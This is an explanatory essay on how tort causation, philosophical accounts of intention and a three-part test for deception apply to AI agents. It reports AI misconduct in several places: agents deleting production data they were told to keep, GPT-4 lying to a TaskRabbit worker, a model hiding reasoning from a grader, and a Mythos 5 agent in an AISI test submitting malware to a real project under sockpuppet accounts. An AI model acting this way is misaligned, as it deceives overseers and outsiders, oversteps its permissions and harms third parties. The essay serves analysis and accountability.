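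Section 34 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies when an independent act or a force of nature also caused the harm. It limits liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (quoted in Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009). Open Casebook, an online torts textbook, notes that the third Restatement drops the word "superseding" but reaches much the same results as the second. In the garden firm's case, the rule covers the lost records, because the risk of such losses is what makes a broad credential careless. If a technician had crashed her car on the way to restore the table, the credential would also be a but-for cause of the crash, but the rule would not cover it, because car crashes are not among the risks that make broad credentials careless.

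Courts were once more willing to shift all responsibility to a later wrongdoer. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) describes *Watson v. Kentucky*, in which a railway carelessly spilled petrol in a street and a fire followed. The railway would have remained liable if a man had dropped a match while lighting his cigar, but not if he had lit the petrol on purpose. Most courts no longer treat deliberate acts differently and ask only whether the act was foreseeable. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, knocking a worker into a container of boiling liquid. The court let a jury decide whether the contractor, which had failed to secure the site, should have foreseen such an accident.

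### Can a model's unexpected act break the chain?

These cases involve a second person, who acted after the defendant. With an AI agent, it is less clear that there is a second actor. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on agents and tort law, asks whether the one acting is the human who gave the instruction, the developer who built the agent's capabilities or the system that chose how to proceed. A developer or operator who wants to avoid liability has reason to name the system. The argument would go like this:

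1. A later act relieves an earlier careless party if it was independent of that party's carelessness and not reasonably foreseeable.
2. After the developer had released the model and the firm had put it to work, the agent chose the deletion from options that nobody had listed for it.
3. Neither the developer nor the firm could reasonably have foreseen that choice.
4. The agent's act therefore relieves them both.

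There is a serious case for the third premise. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) summarises Yavar Bathaee's point that models can base decisions on relationships no human can visualise. If the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, it seems odd to expect a "reasonable person" to do so. The garden firm's case adds support, because the agent restated the ban and then broke it. A person who did that would be a deliberate wrongdoer, like the man who lights the petrol on purpose. The firm had forbidden the act that caused the loss, and the developer may have trained the model to obey such instructions. Holding them liable anyway can look like making them insurers of whatever the agent does.

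The second premise doesn't establish the independence that the first requires. Under a Colorado ruling that the court in *Garcia* cited, a later cause must be fully independent of the original negligence and must not have been set in motion by it. Unlike a stranger with a match, the agent acted because the firm had started it, and on a disposition that the developer's training had produced.

Abungu disputes the third premise. He argues that the unpredictability comes from opacity and autonomy, which result from "abstraction choices": developers choose designs that perform better but are harder to interpret, and they give up direct control so that the agents can work alone. He thinks it would be unfair to let developers use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. Rane (2026) adds in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the creators of AI systems know to expect unexpected behaviour, while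 consumers do not.

If it is careless to release or run an agent without adequate safeguards, that is largely because the agent may do harmful things that nobody asked for. An unrequested deletion is one of those things, so it doesn't excuse the carelessness. Judge Richard Posner, whom Kowert quotes, argued similarly that a zoo that lets a tiger escape can't avoid liability by saying that the tiger did the mauling.

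The tiger argument applies only if somebody was careless, which the injured party still has to prove. A developer that tested thoroughly, and a firm that issued a narrow credential, might have done everything reasonable and still suffered a loss. The argument also depends on how broadly one describes the risk. "The agent may do something harmful" covers every possible accident, so foreseeability would no longer limit liability, while no developer could foresee that "the agent will empty this table at half past four". Abungu expects injured people to describe the risk broadly and defendants to describe it narrowly. He would let courts use broad categories, such as misalignment, malfunction and misuse, to decide whether a developer owed a duty of care. Juries would still look at the particular facts to decide whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. His proposal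 covers only personal injury, so it would not apply to a deleted customer table, which is an economic loss.

A description between these extremes seems fairest: to finish a task, an agent that can delete data destroys data it was told to keep. By 2026 a leading developer would struggle to call that unforeseeable. Much of METR's collection of agent incidents, for example, comes from Anthropic's own system cards. Unforeseeability is a more plausible defence for new kinds of behaviour. In the Hugging Face incident, an attack was a foreseeable danger once OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards, but it is harder to say whether the company should have expected the agents to organise themselves through a message board.

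An operator may know much less than a developer, and Rane would judge each party by what it knew, or should have known, about the system's tendencies. But an operator that knows of a flaw and handles it badly may take over responsibility from the developer. In *Braun v. New Hope Township*, another of Kowert's cases, a farmer broke a "road closed" sign and the township put it back in the wrong place. After an accident a month later, the court held that the township's careless repair relieved the farmer of responsibility. A firm that knew its model habitually broke rules, and relied on one more line in the system prompt to stop it, would resemble the township.

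On balance, the tiger argument is better for harms of a known kind. A court that accepts it can still hold more than one party responsible, because juries can divide the fault, as they did in *Garcia*. Kowert expected that fault would usually be divided in cases involving AI developers too. Rane reports that in a recent case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, Tesla argued that the driver should have intervened, but the jury was not persuaded. That case concerned a driver's failure to act, so it doesn't show how a court would treat an agent that deliberately broke a rule.

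In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would reverse the old rule that deliberate wrongdoing breaks the chain of causation. If a model behaves much like a person committing an intentional wrong or a crime, that behaviour would count against the developer, and the injured party could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan also points out that relying on liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A developer might, for example, stop publishing the system cards that make a harm foreseeable.

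### How lay people assign causes

Juries usually decide proximate cause, so it matters how people without legal training think about it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado studied this through five online experiments with people in the UK and the US, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a short story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user named Henry Brown. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated how far each party had caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

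The stories differ in how much the AI decides. With low AI agency, Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank. With medium agency, he asks it only to "generate money quickly" and it chooses hacking. With high agency, he only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI adopts both the goal and the method. The table gives the average ratings for causing the loss.

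| Story | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack | 82 | 62 | – |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | – |
| AI chooses the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | – |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 84 | 56 | – |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | – |
| Human orders the hack, developer had ignored a warning from its tests | 86 | 54 | 78 |
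| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer had tested too little | 38 | 73 | 82 |

Participants' judgments of cause depended heavily on who chose the hacking. When Brown ordered it, they rated him as more of a cause than the AI, with an effect size of 0.52. (By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.) When the AI chose it, they rated the AI as more of a cause than Brown, with effect sizes of 0.69 when the AI chose only the hacking (medium agency) and 0.58 when it also chose the goal (high agency). The difference between these two conditions was not significant, although the high-agency story described the AI as seeking power.

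Swapping the roles showed that participants rated a human hacker higher than an AI hacker. A human who chose to hack the bank was rated 93, while an AI that made the same choice was rated 80. When the hacker was following orders, the ratings were 84 for a human and 62 for an AI. A causal model would have the same equations whichever of them did the hacking, so the gap must come from something else. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less able to depart from its instructions.

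When a developer was added to the story, the user's ratings fell most clearly at medium agency, from 51 to 38 for causing the loss and from 50 to 36 for blame. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a direct test did not find that the user's rating had fallen significantly more than the AI's, and the two groups of participants came from separate experiments. The new story also said that Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The developer was careless in both stories, so its high ratings do not show how people would judge a developer that had tested properly.

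In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown made the same vague request as before, but his rating fell to 25, about half what it was when the story described a single system. Describing in more detail how the agent worked was apparently enough to make its user seem less of a cause.

The ratings do not match but-for causation either. In the story where Brown orders the hack and the developer has ignored a warning, participants put the chance of the loss at 59 out of 100 without Brown and 24 without the AI. They thought the AI made the bigger difference, yet they rated Brown much higher as a cause. In written explanations from the first experiment, participants often mentioned intent, foreseeability, autonomy and broken norms, which a court would consider separately from cause in fact.

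Carro and Lagnado present their work as a description of how people judge, not a standard for judging correctly. It can help a lawyer predict how a jury will judge an AI case, though findings from one story about bank hacking may not apply to cases of deleted databases or injured patients. The medium-agency story also stated outright that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the accounts, which investigators would have to establish for themselves. At PocketOS, the dispute was over whether the agent had made that kind of decision or had merely misjudged what its command would do.

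## When an AI system can be said to intend something

In the functional sense, a system intends an outcome only if it acted because of that outcome and did not merely produce it. To settle a dispute like the one over PocketOS, investigators need to know what this "because" means. Philosophers disagree about that, and their disagreement carries over into disputes about AI.

### Reasons, plans and predictions

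A person can intend to do something next week, do something intentionally, or do one thing with the intention of achieving another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task of the philosophy of intention is to explain what these have in common. After an incident, investigators mostly want to know about the third kind of intention, such as what an agent was trying to achieve when it deleted a volume.

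Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. "To fill the tank" answers it by giving a reason for acting, while someone who says "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question. The same action can have many descriptions, and a person may know they are doing it under some descriptions but not others. Anscombe imagined a man working the handle of a pump. He is moving his arm, pumping water, filling a house's supply and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people inside. If he wants to kill them, he does each of these things in order to do the next. If he knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job, that answer does not make the poisoning intentional.

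If the PocketOS agent's explanation is accurate, its act was, in Anscombe's terms, intentional under the description "deleting a volume" but not under the description "destroying live data". But Anscombe thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, and nobody can assume this of a language model. When a model is asked to explain an action, it writes a plausible account based on the conversation so far, which may not match what caused the action. Some philosophers influenced by Anscombe hold that acting for a reason requires this kind of self-knowledge, and that animals have purposes without it. On their view, AI agents may also have purposes without acting for reasons, and the functional sense of intention requires only purposes.

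In Donald Davidson's account, a person's reason for an action combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. People often have several reasons for doing something and act on only one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that only a causal account can identify the reason a person acted on. An AI agent that deletes old records may have had both a deadline to meet and an instruction to save storage space, so finding a motive in its instructions doesn't show that the agent acted on it.

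For Michael Bratman, intentions are parts of plans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, because it need not involve a commitment to act. People tend to keep their intentions without reconsidering them, and they work out how to achieve them as circumstances change. AI agents do something similar within a task. When the PocketOS agent hit a credential mismatch, it kept the goal and searched for another way to reach it. But unless the agent has stored memory, the plan is lost when the conversation ends. A follower of Bratman could accept that agents have intentions during a task but doubt that a model has any between tasks.

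In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) described a strategy for predicting behaviour that he called the intentional stance. You treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. People predict a chess computer this way when they expect it to leave a knight alone because taking it would mean losing a rook. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds "whatever its innards".

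Not everything qualifies as having intentions on this account. Dennett excluded the lectern in his lecture room. One could describe it as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world and succeeding, but that description gives us no predictions that we didn't already have. He argued that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact. Attributing a goal to the garden machinery firm's agent does add predictions. If the agent is trying to finish the import, it will probably look for another route when the firm blocks the deletion, whereas a script that only clears tables will stop with an error. Dennett also accepted that when someone's behaviour is inconsistent enough, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want. Some agents' actions are probably like that, and in those cases an honest investigator would leave the intent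 field blank.

### A formal definition

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) defined acting for a reason mathematically in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

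The full definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let π be the policy that the agent followed, π̂ a policy that it could have followed instead, and U the agent's utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent. E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that chance might bring. The agent intentionally caused an outcome in the actual circumstances if it meets these conditions:

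- The outcome belongs to some set of outcomes, Y, and the actual circumstances belong to the set W in which the analyst guarantees that outcome.
- E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π̂, with Y fixed in W as it would have been under π).
- Y and W contain nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller sets would satisfy the inequality.

Suppose an agent needs access to a server to finish a task, and finishing is worth 1. It has found a password that works nine times in ten. The extra work of using it subtracts 0.1, so this option is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Asking a human takes no extra work, but the human grants access only four times in ten, so asking is worth 0.4. Logging in with the password also slows the server down, which doesn't affect the task.

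| | Use the password | Ask a human |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Access guaranteed either way | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Slowdown guaranteed either way | 0.8 | 0.4 |

"Guaranteed" means that access turns out as it would have with the password, so the agent still fails one time in ten. Asking is then worth 0.9, and the agent would switch to asking, so gaining access was an intended means of finishing the task. If the slowdown is guaranteed instead, asking is still worth 0.4 and the agent would keep using the password, so the slowdown was a side effect. Adding the slowdown to Y alongside access doesn't make it intended either, because access alone satisfies the inequality.

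An agent may also need more than one reason to act. If using the password had no downside and saved time worth 0.1, it would be worth 1.0, and asking would be worth less even if access were guaranteed. Asking would be worth as much only if both the access and the saved time were guaranteed, so the agent would have intended both.

The condition on W makes the first result narrower than it looks. Assume that the human's answer doesn't depend on whether the password works. In 54 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.6), the password works and the human would have refused. Guaranteeing access in only those cases raises the value of asking from 0.4 to 0.94, which is already more than 0.8. Strictly, then, the agent intentionally gained access only where the human would have refused. The appendix to *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that, in general, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only where the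 alternative would have led to a different one.

This requirement has an odd consequence if the garden firm's first agent knew that the backup would empty the table at 4:50 if the first agent did not. Under the definition, the first agent could not have intended the table to be empty at five, because the table would have been empty whatever it did. It could only have intended something that its own command changed, such as having the table empty twenty minutes sooner. That verdict is reasonable for a perfectly rational agent, but seems less so for an assassin who knows that a colleague is waiting to take the same shot.

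### Foreseen side effects

Suppose the agent's instructions forbid it to use passwords that nobody gave it. If the rule were certain to be broken whatever the agent did, that would not make asking a human a better option for the agent. The breach is therefore a side effect, even if the agent restated the rule in its chain of thought before breaking it. Likewise, the garden firm's agent intended to empty the table as a means of finishing the import, but it did not intend to defy the IT department.

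Ward and colleagues deliberately define only direct intent, which covers what an agent wants for its own sake or as a means to something else. Indirect intent also covers the near-certain side effects of what the agent wants. Hal Ashton, whose requirements for a definition of algorithmic intent they discuss, gives the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. The bomber does not seek the deaths but indirectly intends them. Direct intent is better for finding out what an agent was pursuing, but investigators need to ask separately whether the agent foresaw the breach, as METR does when it scores overreach.

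### From utilities to behaviour

The utilities in the password example are invented, and an investigator cannot read a real agent's utilities from its logs. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of the definition, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. An investigator could run the password task again with access already granted. If the agent stopped using the password, that would be evidence that it had used the password in order to gain access.

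The two versions provably agree if the agent chooses optimally after every such change and departs from its usual policy only when another is strictly better. A real agent may not meet these conditions. It might keep using the password out of something like habit, and the test would then miss an intention it had.

The clearest example of the test comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they later put a coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been aiming to collect the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course to collect it.

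Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, by now an old model. Told to make a user say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued when the user said "apple". Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the new sentence named the explosive. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In any experiment that varies an agent's circumstances, the change can affect more than the outcome it was meant to settle.

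### The agent and the process that made it

The behavioural test presupposes that something adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Its example is a mouse in the middle of a strip of three icy squares. The mouse chooses a side and has a 0.75 probability of ending up there, otherwise slipping to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left 30 per cent. If someone swaps the cheese probabilities and the mouse learns of it, the mouse will choose left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

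A thermostat is a less straightforward case. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat and the process that created it are an agent together. They conclude the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies stop changing when training ends.

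Large language models don't fit neatly into either category. Their trained parameters usually stay fixed while they work, but they respond to new information in the conversation, and Ward and colleagues rely on this when they treat GPT-4 as an agent. Checking whether a system adapts during a task could help an investigator decide whether to attribute an aim to it. If the garden firm's agent stops emptying tables when it learns that this no longer helps the import, it has adapted during the task, and it makes sense to attribute the aim to the agent. If it keeps emptying them regardless, its behaviour looks more like the thermostat's, and the explanation lies in its training.

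### Is machine intention a category mistake?

Some critics would reject any attempt to say when an AI system intends something. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at each step, while Kant used autonomy to mean a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law. Confusing the two is a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for attributing a property to something that could not have it. Medsker and Virmani think this mistake does practical harm, because a company that blames a failure on its system's "autonomous behaviour" draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and put it to work. Air Canada tried something like this when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

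The objection can be set out as follows:

1. Only a being that can give itself moral law can bear moral responsibility.
2. No current AI system can do this.
3. So no current AI system bears moral responsibility.

Someone could accept all of this and still say that a system intended an outcome in the functional sense. A dog digs under a fence in order to reach a rabbit, even though it has endorsed no moral principle. The argument would rule out machine intentions only if we also assumed that intending something requires Kantian autonomy, and neither Ward's definition nor Dennett's stance depends on that assumption.

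One of Medsker and Virmani's cases shows why the functional notion is useful. In December 2025 Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had a defect to fix but instead deleted and rebuilt a production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon, which in this case had reason to leave the agent's aims out of its account, called the outage "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the company did not treat the agent's choice of method as a design failure. To make that objection, they have to describe what the agent was trying to do, and they write that it had determined that rebuilding was the most efficient route to a defect-free state.

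Talk of machine intentions can become an excuse, which is a reason to keep the question of what a system intended separate from the question of who is answerable. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, argues that law is a social construct and could hold a system responsible whether or not it is a "real" agent. If legal responsibility doesn't have to depend on whether a system is really an agent, then finding that a system intended to delete something, for example, does not shift responsibility away from its developer or operator.

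### Actors and their characters

Another objection is that language models can take on many roles depending on the prompt. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares them to an accomplished actor. An actor playing a gangster may kneecap rivals on stage, and may even improvise new crimes convincingly, but the audience can't infer from this what the actor wants or predict what the actor will do outside the play. If a model has no single identity behind its roles, it is also unclear whose goal an observer has discovered.

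The comparison with an actor fails because an agent's commands run on whatever systems its operator has connected, so they can do damage that a stage prop can't. Suppose a model plays a diligent engineer who will do anything to meet a deadline, and it deletes a real customer table to meet it. Intention in the functional sense depends only on why the system produced this action in this situation, so we can attribute the intention to the character, provided that the character behaves consistently enough for the attribution to predict anything.

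The objection does succeed against a stronger inference, that a model has a lasting trait because it behaved a certain way once. A prompt that tells a model to achieve its goal at all costs supplies much of the motive. Summerfield and colleagues suggest imagining the same conflict in a harmless setting. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver between the two, and nobody would call that dangerous. A model told both to finish its sums and to shut itself down is in a similar position, but if it sometimes continues with the sums, it will be reported as having resisted shutdown.

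Even so, a role can matter to operators as much as a trait, because they run coding agents thousands of times with broadly similar prompts. If the agent plays an engineer who ignores limits under most of those prompts, it matters little to them whether the model has a different underlying character.

### Washoe, Nim and the scheming debate

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a wider criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee raised by Allen and Beatrix Gardner, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Francine Patterson's gorilla Koko learned more than a thousand signs. Many scientists believed they would soon talk to apes.

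Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had hoped for the same from his chimpanzee, Nim. But when he recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and analysed them statistically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, much as the owner of Clever Hans, a horse famous for doing arithmetic, had unknowingly cued it when to stop tapping its hoof. Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange, with little or no grammar. The evidence fitted a more mundane explanation, that the apes had learned that signing more or less at random would eventually bring food or tickling. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published.

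Summerfield and colleagues see the same problems in studies of scheming: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and overblown interpretation. In one case, a researcher suggested that GPT-4 use the site TaskRabbit, and did the browsing. The widely repeated version has GPT-4 itself deciding to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and then lying to the worker about being blind. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although it might simply have played badly.

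They want better evidence because they take the danger seriously, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They also concede that the analogy with apes fails in one respect, since AI systems are improving fast. Real incidents have weakened their complaint about contrived scenarios, since no researcher wrote a story to lead the PocketOS agent to its token. But their complaint about anecdotes still applies, because PocketOS is a single event and METR chose the cases from its own tests because they were interesting.

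Ward's definition meets some of the critics' demands. It specifies what would count as evidence of an intention and includes a control condition, in which the agent is given the same task but the outcome is guaranteed. An investigator with the logs and access to the model can often return an agent to the moment before it acted, change one thing, and repeat the test many times, which Terrace could not do with Nim's signs.

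### One run, a model and its developer

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a strange result to a tennis player calling a serve out when it was in. The player may have cheated or misjudged the ball, and they argue that one has to see whether it keeps happening to know which. This is a sound way to judge the player's character, but it confuses what the player tends to do with what the player was doing on that point, since a player who cheats only once has still cheated.

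An AI agent's intent in one run is what it was pursuing when it acted, given its instructions and what it had read. A model's disposition is its tendency to form such intentions across many situations. Suppose investigators repeat the password task 200 times, and the agent uses the password to get in three times. Its intention in each of those three runs is the same as it would be if it had done so in 150 runs. But an operator would reasonably treat a model that did it 150 times very differently, and only that result would suggest that the next firm to use the model should expect the same. Summerfield and colleagues call this tendency propensity and distinguish it from capability. A model may be able to break into a server when told to and never do so otherwise. They consider such a model the smaller risk, because people can tell an obedient model what to do.

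A system's goal can differ from what the people who developed it intended. The CoinRun agent headed for the end of the level although the researchers had rewarded it for getting the coin, so an investigator who inferred its goal from theirs would have been wrong. A company is in the same position as those researchers if it rewards a model for finishing tasks and doesn't notice that breaking rules helps the model finish them. By the test of Bob's garage, the company intends the model to finish tasks, and the rule-breaking is a side effect, though the company may still have been careless.

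The people who build a system can also intend a harm that the system does not. Criminals might build a password-harvesting tool on a language model and tell the model that it works for a bank's help desk. When it asks a customer for a password, the model may be aiming only to restore the customer's account, while the criminals intend theft.

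## When an AI system can be said to have deceived someone

Criminals might use an AI model to run a fake help desk and tell the model that the help desk belongs to a bank. A customer who types in a password then believes that a bank is asking for it, and the model's messages caused this false belief. But the messages were true according to the information the model was given, so it would be odd to accuse the model of deceiving anyone.

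Deception is intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. To find that an AI system deceived someone, an investigator has to establish three things:

- Effect: something the system wrote or did caused somebody to believe something false.
- Knowledge: the system's own information showed that it was false.
- Aim: the system acted as it did because the false belief would help it get what it was pursuing.

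If there was knowledge and an aim but nobody believed the falsehood, the system only attempted to deceive.

A system's information includes its instructions, the files it has read and the record of its earlier steps. In the functional sense, it believes something if it acts as though that were true. If the garden machinery firm's agent reports that it has backed up the customer table, then avoids every step that would need the backup, its later choices are evidence that it did not believe its report. An investigator can check whether the agent aimed to make the firm believe in the backup by asking, as Ward and colleagues did about Bob's garage, whether it would still have had a reason to write the report if the firm were going to believe that anyway.

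A system can also deceive without writing anything false. For example, an agent asked what it has deleted could reply with an accurate list of everything it kept.

### Errors, inventions, orders and fictions

Many false statements by AI systems fail at least one of these conditions. If the firm's agent looks in the test database by mistake, finds 60,000 records there and reports that the live table is intact, it has made an error rather than deceived anyone, because the information it had supported what it wrote.

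Confabulation is harder to tell apart from deception. A system confabulates when it fills a gap with a plausible statement that nothing in its information supports or contradicts. For example, an agent asked when the last backup ran might answer "two o'clock this morning" without having seen any record of backups. An agent that is only filling gaps should sometimes make its own work look worse than it was, so deception becomes more likely if every invention makes the work look finished. However, training that rewards finished-looking work could produce the same pattern in a model that has no information about the truth.

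An operator can also order a falsehood. Suppose the firm's system prompt instructs the agent to tell customers that there is no outage, while the agent has access to the outage logs. The agent's messages meet all three conditions, because it misleads the customers in order to follow the instruction. But the firm chose to mislead them, so a record that listed only the agent as the deceiver would be incomplete.

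When a user asks a model to play a butler who denies a murder, the denial is not deception, because nobody is supposed to believe it. Cases are harder to judge when only one side treats the exchange as fiction. For example, an agent may respond to a stranger as if they were an invented character in an exercise, while the stranger takes its messages at face value.

In the best-known early case, in 2023, testers from the group now called METR had GPT-4 ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a test meant to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which the testers had told to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the test. The excuse was deceptive despite the human help that Summerfield and colleagues stress,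 because it was false by GPT-4's own information and served to get the test solved.

### Who was deceived

An agent misleads its user if it reports unfinished work as done, and it misleads its operator if it hides its actions from the people who monitor it. METR's deception scores measure this sort of concealment. Users and operators have some protection, because they set the agent's task or permissions and can usually inspect its logs.

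It is less clear whether an agent can deceive an automated grader, a program that scores its work. A script that checks whether a file exists has no beliefs, so an agent that satisfies it with an empty file is reward hacking, not deceiving the script. The agent may still deceive the people who rely on the score. If the grader is itself a language model, it can be said to have beliefs in the functional sense. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the US think tank IST, describes a training episode in which an Anthropic model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from a grader and left that reasoning out of its scratchpad.

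Outsiders have the least protection. They haven't agreed to anything, can't see the agent's instructions, and may not know they are dealing with an AI system.

### Mythos 5 and the open-source maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into, for instance to find protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the exercise consisted of 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters that developers normally use to block hacking.

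On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. AISI then reviewed the records and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. Two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. There were no unsanctioned actions in the 44 runs of the other five models.

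Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and the runs influenced one another, so these figures should not be read as rates of misbehaviour. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left there.

AISI's technical report, quoted on software developer Willison's blog (2026), describes the most serious run. The agent searched the internet for keywords from its task and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It offered the project a bug fix that contained hidden malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and emailed two of them under invented identities. It also opened a second GitHub account to pose as another person who supported the fix.

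Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the fix contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent denied this from its first account. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before commenting from its other account, so that the comment would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the second account to vouch for the code and the first to thank the second for its "independent verification". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that the agent replaced the hidden code with a new version while publicly claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

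AISI accepts that its own set-up contributed. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The prompt is only part of the explanation, because in some runs the agent took unsanctioned actions even though it had the instructions it needed. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* quotes the technical report as saying that AISI also had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

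### Effect, knowledge and aim in the AISI case

The agent tried to create several false beliefs, and the evidence for them differs.

| What the agent wanted believed | By whom | Effect | Knowledge | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second account belonged to an independent reviewer | The maintainer | Unknown | Yes, the agent had opened both accounts | Yes, to get the code accepted |
| The fix contained nothing harmful | The maintainer | No, he refused it | Yes, the agent had hidden the code | Yes, to get the code accepted |
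| The emails came from other people | Two maintainers | Unknown | Yes, the agent had invented the senders | Yes, to get the code accepted |
| A bot had approved the fix | The next AI agent to read the page | Unknown | Yes, the agent had written the bot's message itself | Probably, to get the code accepted |

The planned delay is the best evidence of the agent's aim. Waiting a few minutes did not improve the code, and could help only by making readers more likely to think that two separate people had looked at it.

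Whether the agent actually deceived anyone is harder to establish. Nobody persuaded the maintainer that the code was safe, and a member of the public who ran it already suspected it and used an isolated environment. The maintainer may have believed for a while that the two accounts belonged to different people, but the published reports do not settle this. On this evidence, "attempted deception" is the safer description. AISI's own wording varies, from "potentially deceptive behaviours" in one place to "goal-directed deception" in another. The difference between an attempt and a success matters a great deal for the maintainer but little for judging the model, since the attempt failed because other people were alert, not because the agent changed what it was doing.

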